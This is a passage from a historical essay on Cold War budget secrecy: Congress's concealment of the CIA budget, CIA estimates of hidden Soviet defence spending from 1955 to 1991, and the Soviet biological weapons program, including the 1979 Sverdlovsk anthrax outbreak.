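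William Colby, the CIA's director during the inquiry, replied that Congress could choose the form of the account. He cited the drafting history, in which George Mason proposed an annual account but James Madison persuaded the others to require one "from time to time", at the legislature's discretion. Patrick Henry objected that this would make concealment possible, but Madison's wording survived. Colby also cited the provision that lets Congress keep parts of its proceedings secret.

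The committee answered that Madison's side had been arguing about deadlines. They thought a fixed date would produce incomplete accounts and ridiculed the idea that Congress would use its discretion to hide information forever. Henry did predict concealment, but he opposed the Constitution and had reason to give the clause its worst reading. The Constitution expressly permits secrecy for congressional proceedings, but the accounts clause contains no such exception.

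Another defence was that the correct grand total satisfied the clause. The committee observed that, by this reasoning, Congress could appropriate all the government's money to one agency and let that agency secretly pay the others.

Colby's argument about detail was stronger. Nobody at the Constitutional Convention had expected the government to account for every shilling, and the clause does not say how much it must publish. The committee suggested a test from *United States v. Robel* (1967), a Supreme Court case on freedom of association. Under that test, the government could withhold only information whose publication would endanger security. Publishing a single total for intelligence might be enough to meet it, but publishing false figures for other agencies would be much harder to defend.

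William Richardson, a taxpayer, tried to get the courts to settle the question. According to the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Richardson* (1974), he argued that the certificate provision was unconstitutional and sought an order stopping the Treasury from presenting the Combined Statement as the account that the Constitution required.

A federal court will hear such a claim only from someone with standing, which usually requires a particular injury rather than a grievance shared by every taxpayer. An appeals court decided that Richardson had standing. EBSCO's *United States v. Richardson* records that the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four, so it never ruled on whether the secret budget was lawful. Anyone else would struggle to establish standing too, because it is hard to prove a particular injury from spending that one is not allowed to see. In practice,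 the decision left Congress to enforce the clause, even though its own leaders were helping to hide the money.

### The Church and Pike committees

Many members of Congress had not wanted to know more. In 1956 Senator Richard Russell opposed a proposal for a joint intelligence committee because he doubted that extra scrutiny would save much money or produce much more intelligence. According to a CIA review of his book, the historian David Barrett found no record of the agency briefing Congress in advance about a specific covert operation until the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

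Congress once financed such work openly by voting money for liberation movements in communist countries. The Soviet Union and the United Nations criticised the measure, and Dulles told its sponsor that the CIA did not need the money. The episode gave members some reason to prefer secrecy.

In 1975 both houses of Congress opened inquiries, the Senate's chaired by Frank Church and the House's by Otis Pike. The Church Committee reconstructed the budget system from a former budget director's letter, the record of debates in Congress and the testimony of former intelligence officials. It also made a preliminary study of past CIA budgets. According to its report, the Pike Committee surveyed ten years of covert action, from support for election candidates to arms transfers, and examined three projects more closely.

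The agencies still had some control over what the public could read. According to a note in the Senate report, they reviewed it for security, and the Church Committee then conferred with them about what should remain classified.

Congress showed little willingness to examine the CIA's budget. In September 1975 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee invited every member of the House to read the closed hearings on it, though they could not take notes or remove documents. Yet the full committee voted not to receive the CIA figures from its subcommittee. In the Senate, neither the full Appropriations Committee nor the chamber as a whole received the figures, even in secret session.

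Colby's best practical argument for secrecy used the example of the U-2. He said the CIA's budget had risen noticeably while Lockheed was building the plane. If the Soviet Union had seen that rise and heard that money was going to an aircraft manufacturer and a camera maker, it could have guessed what was coming and started sooner on weapons to shoot the plane down.

The Church Committee replied that a budget could rise because of inflation, a reorganisation or a new covert operation. To identify an aircraft, the Soviet Union would also have needed technical information that the CIA guarded more closely than its total budget. The committee's study of past budgets found that major new activities did not always produce a visible rise, and that some rises remained hard to explain. Even so, it thought the argument deserved further study for individual agencies.

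The case for hiding the total for all intelligence agencies was weaker. Helms thought publication might be acceptable because the sum was so large. James Schlesinger, another former CIA director, considered the security risk minimal, but he worried that Congress might cut a published figure by 15 or 20 per cent "just for good measure". The committee pointed out that this meant denying Congress information because it might use its power over spending.

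The Church Committee recommended publishing the total budget for national intelligence, and the Pike Committee also recommended disclosing budget totals. When the Senate report appeared in April 1976, the total was still classified.

### What the intelligence committees changed

The Pike Committee also recommended a permanent intelligence committee for the House. The Senate established one in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. These committees improved oversight. Previously, a few senior members of the Appropriations Committees had handled the CIA's budget alongside much else, and they did not have to tell their colleagues they were doing so. The new committees had publicly named members who were assigned to intelligence and recommended how much the agencies could spend.

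But the rest of Congress and the public still saw very little. In its report on the fiscal 1978 budget, the Senate Intelligence Committee said it could not disclose the details of its recommendations because they were classified, so it put the full recommendations in a classified report. The table in the public report gave sums for the CIA's retirement system and a small coordinating staff, but none for intelligence activities. The committee also held hearings on whether to publish the total intelligence budget, but the government did not publish it regularly for decades.

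The new committees also had to share jurisdiction over intelligence with the committees on appropriations, the armed forces and foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* reports the criticism that this overlap has left them with too little authority and expertise, and the opposing view that it lets more members learn about secret work. Under either view, the constitutional objection remained, because although more legislators now knew the true figures, Congress still voted on appropriations that concealed them, and the public accounts still listed the CIA's money under other names.

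## Estimating the military spending the Soviet Union concealed, 1955 to 1991

While the CIA was hiding its own budget under other agencies' headings, its analysts were trying to estimate how much military spending the Soviet Union hid in much the same way. Each year the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, approved a budget with a single line for defence. Time reported that line as 17.8 billion rubles for 1970. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (Harrison, 2003) puts it between 17 and 18 billion throughout the 1970s and early 1980s. By 1987 it had risen to 20.2 billion.

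The published Soviet defence budget for 1980 amounted to 2.8 per cent of gross national product. Soviet citizens spent more than this on sugar and sweets in state shops, according to an article from the Hoover Institution. The United States was then spending 6 per cent of a much larger economy on comparable forces.

Western analysts could see that the published Soviet defense figure was too low for the forces it was supposed to fund. According to CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending*, the Soviet Union added a million men and over 2,000 intercontinental missiles between 1960 and 1974. In CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), the agency's director put true spending for 1968, including space, at 21 to 23 billion rubles or more. In 1985 CIA analysts called the published figure "patently false".

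Two former officials of the Soviet defence industry, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research to the budget heading for financing the national economy, leaving little beyond running costs in the defence line. They implied that this began in or after 1963, when Soviet leaders were proposing mutual cuts in military budgets and wanted to appear to be making some. But they also gave the true figure for 1960 as 15.3 billion rubles, when the published one was 9.3 billion, and Harrison concludes that the falsification started some years earlier. The Soviet government had also falsified its defence budget from 1931 to 1935 to influence disarmament talks in Geneva, while keeping a second, true set of accounts for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

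### Counting the forces and pricing them

From the mid-1950s, CIA analysts set aside the published defense line in the Soviet budget and built their own estimates from counts of men, weapons and bases. CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a secret memorandum, describes this "building block" system as it stood in December 1976. The analysts multiplied each count by a cost and added up the results in a computer model with 45 expenditure accounts.

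The analysts' counts were good for conspicuous objects. For construction, they had data on about 95 per cent of missile sites, airfields and nuclear stores, but on only 5 to 10 per cent of naval facilities and 5 per cent or less of ground forces facilities. For weapons, they needed to know how many the Soviet Union bought each year. When they had no production data, they estimated what Soviet units would require, and for some items they relied on American practice.

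The analysts then estimated what it would cost to build each weapon to the Soviet design in an American factory, with American wages and profits. A well-understood weapon might get its own engineering study. For most weapons, the analysts used formulas derived from the cost of American ones and adjusted the result to "Sovietize" it. They gave some cheap items the price of the nearest American equivalent. If an analyst mistook a plain design for a complicated one, the error affected the estimated cost of every unit produced. Some of the costing methods still in use in 1976 dated from 1959.

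The analysts derived most ruble costs from these dollar costs. They compared the Soviet prices they had with their own dollar estimates and applied the resulting ratio to other products of the same industry. They knew most about ships because they had a large sample of merchant ship prices. For ammunition and most land arms, they extrapolated from tanks and motor vehicles. A single bad ratio could therefore distort a whole category of weapons. Even a genuine price list might mislead. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) explains that the Soviet state set weapons prices by decree and held down military pay through conscription.

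Finally the analysts added pay, upkeep and research. They estimated upkeep largely from the number of weapons and American experience of maintaining them. They could count little of the research directly, so they had to return to Soviet financial statistics. They took published spending on "science" and a total that a Soviet official had mentioned in 1975, and tried to separate military from civilian spending. The memorandum describes these research estimates as "of the lowest confidence", yet research made up about a fifth of the ruble total.

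Adding up the identifiable parts of a military budget may also give a total well below the real one. In the 1950s a team from RAND, an American research institute, tried to account for the US Air Force's budget and could explain only about half of it, even with the official figures, according to *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*.

Still, estimating the cost of weapons could show that a count of them was implausible. Noren, a former CIA economist, describes an early case in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. An intelligence forecast projected very large numbers of Soviet and Chinese fighters and air defence missiles. CIA economists objected that building so many would slow the growth of heavy industry and require a far bigger electronics industry than anyone expected.

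### Two price lists, two answers

Even perfect counts and prices would not have settled which superpower spent more, because the answer could depend on whether forces were priced in dollars or rubles. Suppose country A has four soldiers and one aircraft, while country B has two soldiers and three aircraft. If a soldier and an aircraft cost 10 dollars each, both forces cost 50 dollars. If a soldier costs 2 rubles and an aircraft costs 10, A's force costs 18 rubles and B's costs 34.

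| Country | Soldiers | Aircraft | Total at dollar prices | Total at ruble prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 4 + 30 = 34 |

In dollars the two countries spend the same, but in rubles A spends only 53 per cent as much as B. The two ratios differ even though every count and price is correct, which economists call an index-number problem. A country's forces tend to look more expensive in foreign prices, because countries use more of whatever is cheap at home. The Soviet Union, with its many poorly paid conscripts, resembled country A. The geometric mean of the two ratios, about 73 per cent here, is a compromise that doesn't correspond to either country's actual costs.

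The economist Franklyn Holzman argued from 1980 that this bias inflated the CIA's dollar comparisons. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* had put the Soviet total for 1976 about a third above American spending. The agency's method gives Holzman's argument some support. It priced Soviet soldiers at American rates of pay and updated those rates every year, so an American military pay rise increased the estimated cost of the Soviet army. Operating costs, which include pay, made up over 65 per cent of the dollar estimate but about 40 per cent of the ruble one.

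The CIA had two replies. The first was that it had never claimed that dollar costs measured what the Soviet Union spent. Its analysts considered dollar costs their best guide to trends and the only way to compare particular missions, such as strategic forces. The second was that CIA analysts had repeated the comparison in rubles in the early 1980s and still found that Soviet costs were higher than American ones. If the bias explained the whole gap, the ruble comparison should have removed it. But that comparison needed ruble prices for American weapons that no Soviet factory had made, so it was much less certain than the dollar one. Conscript pay was also a poor measure of the cost of manpower, since it did not show what the same men would have produced in a factory.

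### The 1976 revision

Until 1976 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union got its weapons very cheaply. It estimated that the Soviets spent about 28 billion rubles in 1974 on military and space programs that would have cost more than $100 billion to reproduce in the United States. By those figures, each ruble bought over $3.50 worth of military goods.

The Department of Defense (1975) argued in a memorandum that defence was much more likely to take 10 to 20 per cent of Soviet GNP than the 6 to 8 per cent estimated in past CIA studies. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the director of the department's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Senator William Proxmire that the share had been 15 per cent all along and that the earlier estimates had been wrong.

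In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion. On the new estimates, defence took 11 to 13 per cent of GNP, depending on the definition. According to Noren, about 90 per cent of the increase came from a new understanding of ruble prices and costs. The same tanks and missiles had taken far more of the country's resources than analysts had thought, which implied that Soviet defence industry was a good deal less efficient. The CIA had not discovered a larger army, and its estimate of what Soviet forces would cost in dollars hardly changed.

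Part of the evidence for the CIA's revised estimate was a report that the Soviet Union had actually spent 50 billion rubles on its military in 1970. According to Harrison, the CIA claimed that its repricing would have led to the same revision without this figure. Critics thought the agency had merely adjusted its method to match the report. Outsiders could not check because the CIA did not publish the prices and quantities behind its totals.

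Many readers in Washington took the revision as a sign that the estimates as a whole were unreliable. David Chu, an assistant secretary of defense, later told a panel reviewing the estimates that distrust of them was growing, and a Senate staff member complained to the panel about sudden shifts like the one in 1976. Noren regrets that confidence fell just as better technical collection was improving the counts. Although he had helped produce the estimates, his complaint is reasonable, because a revision of prices was no reason to distrust the number of missiles.

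A separate argument that year concerned what Soviet leaders meant to do with their forces. The CIA allowed a committee of outside critics, later known as Team B, to challenge its judgments on this question. The committee, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority. Gil reported in January 1977, in *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals Causes Controversy Among Observers*, that some academics had attacked the resulting estimate. The new spending figures could not settle the dispute, because devoting 12 per cent of output to defence could mean that a government was preparing to win a war or that it was paying too much for its weapons.

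### The plateau nobody expected

After the revision, the CIA expected spending to keep rising. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put annual growth at 4 to 5 per cent, and later assessments projected the same rate into the 1980s. A 1981 study drew on more than 40 research projects to examine the weapons under development, and concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the decade to pay for them.

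In 1982 the CIA reviewed its estimates and found that Soviet weapons procurement had stopped growing around 1976 and that growth in total defence spending had slowed substantially. It announced the result in 1983. This time the analysts had misjudged what the Soviet Union was buying. They had based their estimates on the money needed to complete programs under way, and had not allowed enough for production delays or decisions to buy less.

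Noren reports that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new finding, because President Ronald Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace. Analysts suggested several causes for the slowdown in published papers, including technical delays, transport bottlenecks and perhaps a deliberate decision. In a later draft, which the agency never issued, analysts argued that Soviet planners had most probably written the slowdown into their five-year plan. The analysts did publish the plateau itself, which counts against the idea that their figures merely served the case for higher American spending.

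### The critics who thought the CIA too low

William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde believed that the agency was still missing much of Soviet military spending. Using published Soviet statistics, Lee took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian users received, and treated most of the remainder as weapons. Soviet officials had feared this calculation, and Harrison cites a 1937 document from their archives in which they recognised that such figures could reveal military purchases.

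The method's weakness is that it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. If industry makes 100 billion rubles' worth of machinery and civilians take 80 billion, the military gets 20 billion. A 5 per cent error in the civilian figure, or 4 billion, then changes the military figure by a fifth.

Rosefielde used the CIA's counts but disputed its treatment of quality. When a new aircraft costs more than an old one, an analyst has to decide how much of the difference is due to inflation and how much to improvements in the aircraft. He thought the CIA attributed too much to inflation and so underestimated how fast Soviet weapons were improving. He concluded that by the 1980s the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability. The CIA answered that other evidence supported its estimates and that other intelligence services accepted them.

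The quarrel became personal, and both men suggested that the CIA had colluded in Soviet disinformation, although their totals were close to the agency's. Harrison collected the rival estimates for 1980, including those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar who tried to reconstruct the hidden flows in Soviet accounts.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
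|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet government, on its 1989 definition | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

SIPRI's figure almost exactly matches the one Soviet officials later acknowledged. The match supports SIPRI's estimate less than it appears to, because the officials may have left out the same hidden costs that SIPRI could not see.

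The share column also depends on the size of the whole economy. Igor Birman, a Soviet émigré economist, argued that the CIA greatly overestimated Soviet output. If he was right, the same spending took a larger share of the economy. In mid-1991 the House intelligence committee commissioned outside economists to review the agency's work on the Soviet economy. Their report, delivered that November, identified flaws in parts of it, though the CIA later maintained that the harshest press criticism contradicted what its analysts had written. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* concedes that the agency pursued "false precision" when it tried to distinguish growth of 2.0 per cent from growth of 2.5 per cent in an economy without real prices. Firth and Noren, who had helped make the military estimates, still defended direct costing in *Soviet defense spending* (1998), after the agency had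 abandoned it.

### 77.3 billion rubles

Senior Russian military sources said that only four people in the Soviet Union had access to the true total of military spending: the party leader, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, recalled that only two or three did.

Gorbachev wanted to convince the West that his country was no threat, and the published budget undermined that effort. According to the Hoover Institution account, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an arms negotiator, the party's Central Committee resolved in November 1986 to be more open about military affairs. The following April Oleg Beliakov, its secretary for the defence industry, reported that the state planners considered it "impermissible" to publish the real figure. He suggested constructing a figure that would include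 the familiar 20 billion rubles and, as a share of the economy, look "not worse" than Western spending, which probably meant no smaller.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected to disclosing the true total. He thought it was so low that foreigners would not believe it, and that Soviet claims to military equality with the United States would look like a bluff. Foreign buyers would also learn how cheaply the Soviet Union made the arms it sold them. At home, he added, the myth of enormous military spending helped to excuse the low standard of living.

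In August 1987 the Soviet leadership postponed publishing its full military spending, promising figures within two or three years. That month a deputy foreign minister admitted that the published defence budget covered only part of the total. In March 1989 the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, still claimed that the military got 3 per cent of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

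On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev told the Congress of People's Deputies, a new legislature, that defence would cost 77.3 billion rubles that year. The Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* reported that this was nearly four times the sum the finance minister had announced the previous autumn. Kataev's papers put Gorbachev's figure at 8.4 per cent of national output. The figure met both of Beliakov's conditions, which is a reason for suspicion but does not prove that officials invented it.

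The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported that the CIA and DIA had recently estimated Soviet military spending at 110 to 125 billion rubles. CIA analysts later thought it might be as high as 130 to 160 billion. Steinberg questioned Soviet statisticians and former defence managers in Moscow and could not arrive at a figure above 133 billion. The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for stronger defences, had claimed a much higher figure, 23 to 25 per cent of GNP. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges that Gorbachev's figure was "probably better than a half-truth".

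In 1991 or 1992, the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a Soviet document dated January 1981. The document gives much larger sums for military spending than anyone else had proposed. Harrison published its contents but could not establish where it came from, so it is weak evidence.

### What counting could reach

Akhromeev thought the true budget was embarrassingly small, while the CIA thought it was far larger than the published one, and both may have been right. Akhromeev was adding up what the military paid. Conscripts, cheap materials and subsidised factories kept those payments low, and civilian ministries and households bore the rest of the cost. Officials in Moscow may never have added up that part. CIA analysts suspected in 1989 that the Soviet administration still did not know the full scale of its defence subsidies, and Harrison, in later work on Soviet secrecy,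 lists an uninformed leadership among its harmful effects. Even the most secret budget in the Kremlin might therefore have recorded appropriations accurately without showing what the military cost the country.

American analysts could count large, fixed things such as missile silos without relying on the Soviet budget. A silo required concrete and labour whatever the budget called it, and the analysts could see nearly all the silos. They were much worse at judging how fast factories were working. They were worse still at judging research, where a military laboratory could look like a civilian one, and their count missed the Soviet biological weapons program.

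The estimates gave American officials better information than the people who voted on the Soviet budget had. In November 1967, Helms briefed on the gap between published and real spending. Soviet legislators got no official admission of its size until May 1989, and a committee of the Supreme Soviet did not expect to receive defence figures to review until the 1990 budget.

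## The Soviet biological weapons program under the treaty that banned it, 1972 to 1992

The Soviet biological weapons program cost too little to show up in estimates of Soviet military spending. *Russia Biological Overview*, from NTI, an American group that works on weapons of mass destruction, puts the program's cost at 100 to 200 million rubles a year at its height. That was about 1 per cent of even the published defence budget. The Soviet government hid the program from its own officials as well as from foreigners, because the program broke a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped to write.

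Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes (quoted in U.S. State Department, 2025). The article also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II requires members to destroy whatever they already have or turn it to peaceful use.

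The ban therefore depends largely on purpose. A laboratory that makes vaccines may keep the same germs as one that makes weapons, so an outsider has to learn how much it keeps and why. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A British draft of 1969 had included some verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it told the other members that it had no biological weapons.

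By 1972, the Soviet Union had possessed biological weapons for decades and was expanding its program. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the leadership decided on the expansion sometime between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, had argued that genetic engineering would produce better weapons and that the United States would probably use it for the same purpose. Several of his former colleagues thought he mainly wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind. He supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine.

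President Richard Nixon had ended the American program in November 1969, but Soviet officials doubted it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. American deception had given the Soviets some reason for doubt. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a covert American effort in the late 1960s to suggest that the country had a clandestine program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". It may have strengthened an existing belief, but the Politburo papers that have reached researchers do not mention it, so it is a weak explanation for the Soviet decision.

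### A civilian body with a military customer

A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise, though NTI dates the founding decree to 1973. Biopreparat made real medicines and published real research, and its scientists could meet Western colleagues without arousing much suspicion. But its only customer for weapons work was the Ministry of Defence, which also supplied many of its staff. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff, a small military office, ran the weapons program and had its own institutes, stockpiles and test site.

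Employees heard different accounts of their work depending on their clearance. The cover story that officials called the "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research, and it did enough of this to satisfy the local population. Employees who needed a better explanation were told the "closed legend", that the institute secretly developed defences against germ warfare. Only people with a special "F" clearance officially learned that the work was for weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its documents and communications.

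The closed legend, that the work was defensive, was useful because the convention allows defensive research. A scientist who saw through the civilian story could still believe that the work was legal. Many may not have known the convention existed. Pravda announced its entry into force without printing Articles I and II, and former Biopreparat scientists have said that nobody told them about it. KGB officers assured them that the United States was doing the same work. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to guess the truth. Some later claims of ignorance are probably self-serving.

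Zilinskas found that even senior people in Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn what the Politburo and the General Staff had decided, or how the military meant to use the weapons. He and Leitenberg asked every former scientist they interviewed about plans for use, but the scientists could only guess from conversations with military colleagues. Secrecy was just as strict on the military side. Another group of researchers interviewed high-level Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993, mostly about nuclear strategy, and Zilinskas writes that the word "biological" never appears in the two resulting volumes. He writes that the program was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal.

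These arrangements make it hard to say how large the program was. NTI puts the total at around 65,000 people, with 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat, about 15,000 under the Ministry of Defence and about 10,000 in a branch of the Ministry of Agriculture that worked on weapons against crops and livestock. These figures add up to between 55,000 and 65,000, so the total matches only the highest Biopreparat figure. NTI counts only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's staff as key scientists and engineers.

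Estimates of the number of sites also vary, from about 38 to about 45 for Biopreparat and from five to at least a dozen for the Ministry of Defence. Some Biopreparat sites did no weapons work, and others were factories that made civilian products but would have switched to weapons in a war. Health ministry institutes also contributed research occasionally. Counting everyone employed at all these places gives a much larger program than counting only those who knowingly worked on weapons. The largest staff figure, 65,000, also seems too broad given the estimated budget. A budget of 200 million rubles a year comes to about 3,000 rubles per person, which had to cover buildings and equipment as well as wages. Either the budget estimate is too low or many of the 65,000 mostly did other work.

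### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The Western press reported the outbreak early in 1980. Later that year Soviet medical and legal journals reported that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it from the animals and their meat. American officials believed that a military laboratory in the city, known as Compound 19, had released anthrax spores into the air.

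The Soviet account had a good deal of truth in it. Anthrax had been common among animals in the region since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it that April. The authorities also behaved as though they believed the account, putting up posters about uninspected meat and burning meat seized at checkpoints on the roads into the city.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking the Soviet government for years to let outside scientists investigate. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths at a series of meetings. They said all the deaths were from intestinal anthrax, which comes from eating infected meat. Meselson and three colleagues attended the meetings and later admitted that they had found the physicians' account plausible, though they thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of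 cases.

They got that evidence after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what the team found on visits to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The team compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes, and interviewed relatives, friends and survivors about where each patient had been before falling ill. They gathered details of 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

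Dead livestock south of the city were consistent with either explanation, but the two predicted different patterns among the human victims. Bad meat should have made people ill wherever families ate it, while a cloud of spores should have infected people downwind. The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked (not the same 66 as the dead, since some of these patients survived). Nine of them lived and worked outside the southern part of the city, where most cases occurred. Five of the nine had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they were probably infected in the daytime that week.

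The researchers next mapped where each of the 66 patients had probably been during the day that week. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, and plotting them at their homes raised the total to 60. Counting those three slightly favours the theory, but 57 out of 66 is already a striking result. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

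The villages where animals had died lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. The team checked weather records from the city's airport, which gave the wind direction every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illnesses, the wind blew along that line only on Monday 2 April. It blew that way in fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after that Monday.

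The autopsies also indicated that the victims had inhaled anthrax. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* records damage typical of inhaled anthrax in the chests of all 42 victims examined. Only nine had inflammation in the lymph nodes that serve the intestine. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that his team's study was "definitive proof".

The study proved that the anthrax had escaped into the air from a military laboratory. It did not show what the laboratory had been doing or how the accident happened, and officers there maintained that they had been developing a vaccine. The team also could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. The Soviet government had lied about how the victims died, but its figure of 64 deaths was close to the 66 that the team documented.

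### Pasechnik's defection

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain (Zilinskas gives the month as March). He described an organisation far larger than British and American intelligence had imagined. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas found earlier Western intelligence on the program "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s.

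That judgment is fair about the program's size, but Western governments had correctly suspected Compound 19 and five other military sites, and the Reagan administration told Congress as early as January 1984 that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. They had missed the role of Biopreparat, whose weapons laboratories passed for civilian ones. If discovery means understanding the program, they discovered it in 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

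The Soviet leadership was already worried about discovery by November 1986, when the Politburo was discussing how to remove stockpiles and filling lines. The reason was that the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions of the deadline, and advanced research continued. Still, the biological convention, which had no verification system, had not led the leadership to plan even this partial dismantling.

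In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors privately protested in Moscow. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum describing the program, with some inaccuracies, and claiming that the United States had one too. Biopreparat and the commission that supervised the arms industry drafted the reply to the ambassadors. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, took the draft to the foreign ministry. Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly told Alibekov that he knew who Alibekov was and that nothing in the draft was true.

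Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he would find out whether the program existed, and later told them that it did not. NTI blames his failure to close it partly on his weak control over the military, and the officers concerned certainly misled other parts of the government. But Zaikov's memorandum shows that Gorbachev knew enough in 1990 to recognise that his denial was false.

### Why London and Washington kept it quiet

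British and American officials told their Soviet counterparts that they wanted to settle the matter privately. They were negotiating large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons with Gorbachev, and Germany was about to reunite. By late 1990 Gorbachev was turning to the KGB and the army for support, and Western governments did not want to publicise a scandal that might bring him down while he was making these concessions. A private approach also let him end the program without admitting that his country had lied about it for 15 years. The Allied powers had kept similarly quiet about the Reichswehr at Geneva in 1926.

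According to NTI, Washington publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention in its 1990 compliance report and again at a 1991 conference of the convention's members. But the American and British governments held back Pasechnik's evidence, which would have made the accusation hard to dismiss. Washington was much blunter about a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review by the American arms control official Christopher Ford, quotes a warning to Moscow that no future agreement on strategic arms would be possible until it corrected that violation.

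Private pressure led to reciprocal visits. In 1991 British and American specialists went to several Soviet institutes, where their hosts denied working on biological weapons. These visits settled very little because the hosts were determined to conceal what the laboratories were for. Soviet specialists also toured American sites and afterwards accused the United States of continuing its own weapons work.

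Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, changed the official position after the Soviet Union dissolved. On 11 April 1992, under American pressure, he confirmed that the Soviet program existed and issued a decree banning offensive work. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the outbreak. Russians heard this from their president 13 years after the deaths and about two and a half years after Pasechnik had talked to the British.

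In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement setting up what became known as the trilateral process. Russia acknowledged past violations and agreed to visits, beginning with non-military sites. The visits to non-military sites largely confirmed what British and American officials already believed, but the Russian military institutes stayed closed. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before opening them, and in return demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without establishing whether Russia had complied.

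The people in charge had little reason to let the process succeed. NTI notes that many of the officers who had run the Soviet program took over Russia's biological defence work and the commission meant to oversee disarmament. Soon after Yeltsin blamed the military for Sverdlovsk, the commission's chairman publicly doubted that the anthrax had come from the military laboratory and promised an investigation of his own. Meselson and colleagues noted in 1994 that the results of that investigation had not appeared. British and American leaders could have complained more forcefully in public, but they feared weakening Yeltsin, as they had earlier feared weakening Gorbachev.

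### How far to trust Alibek

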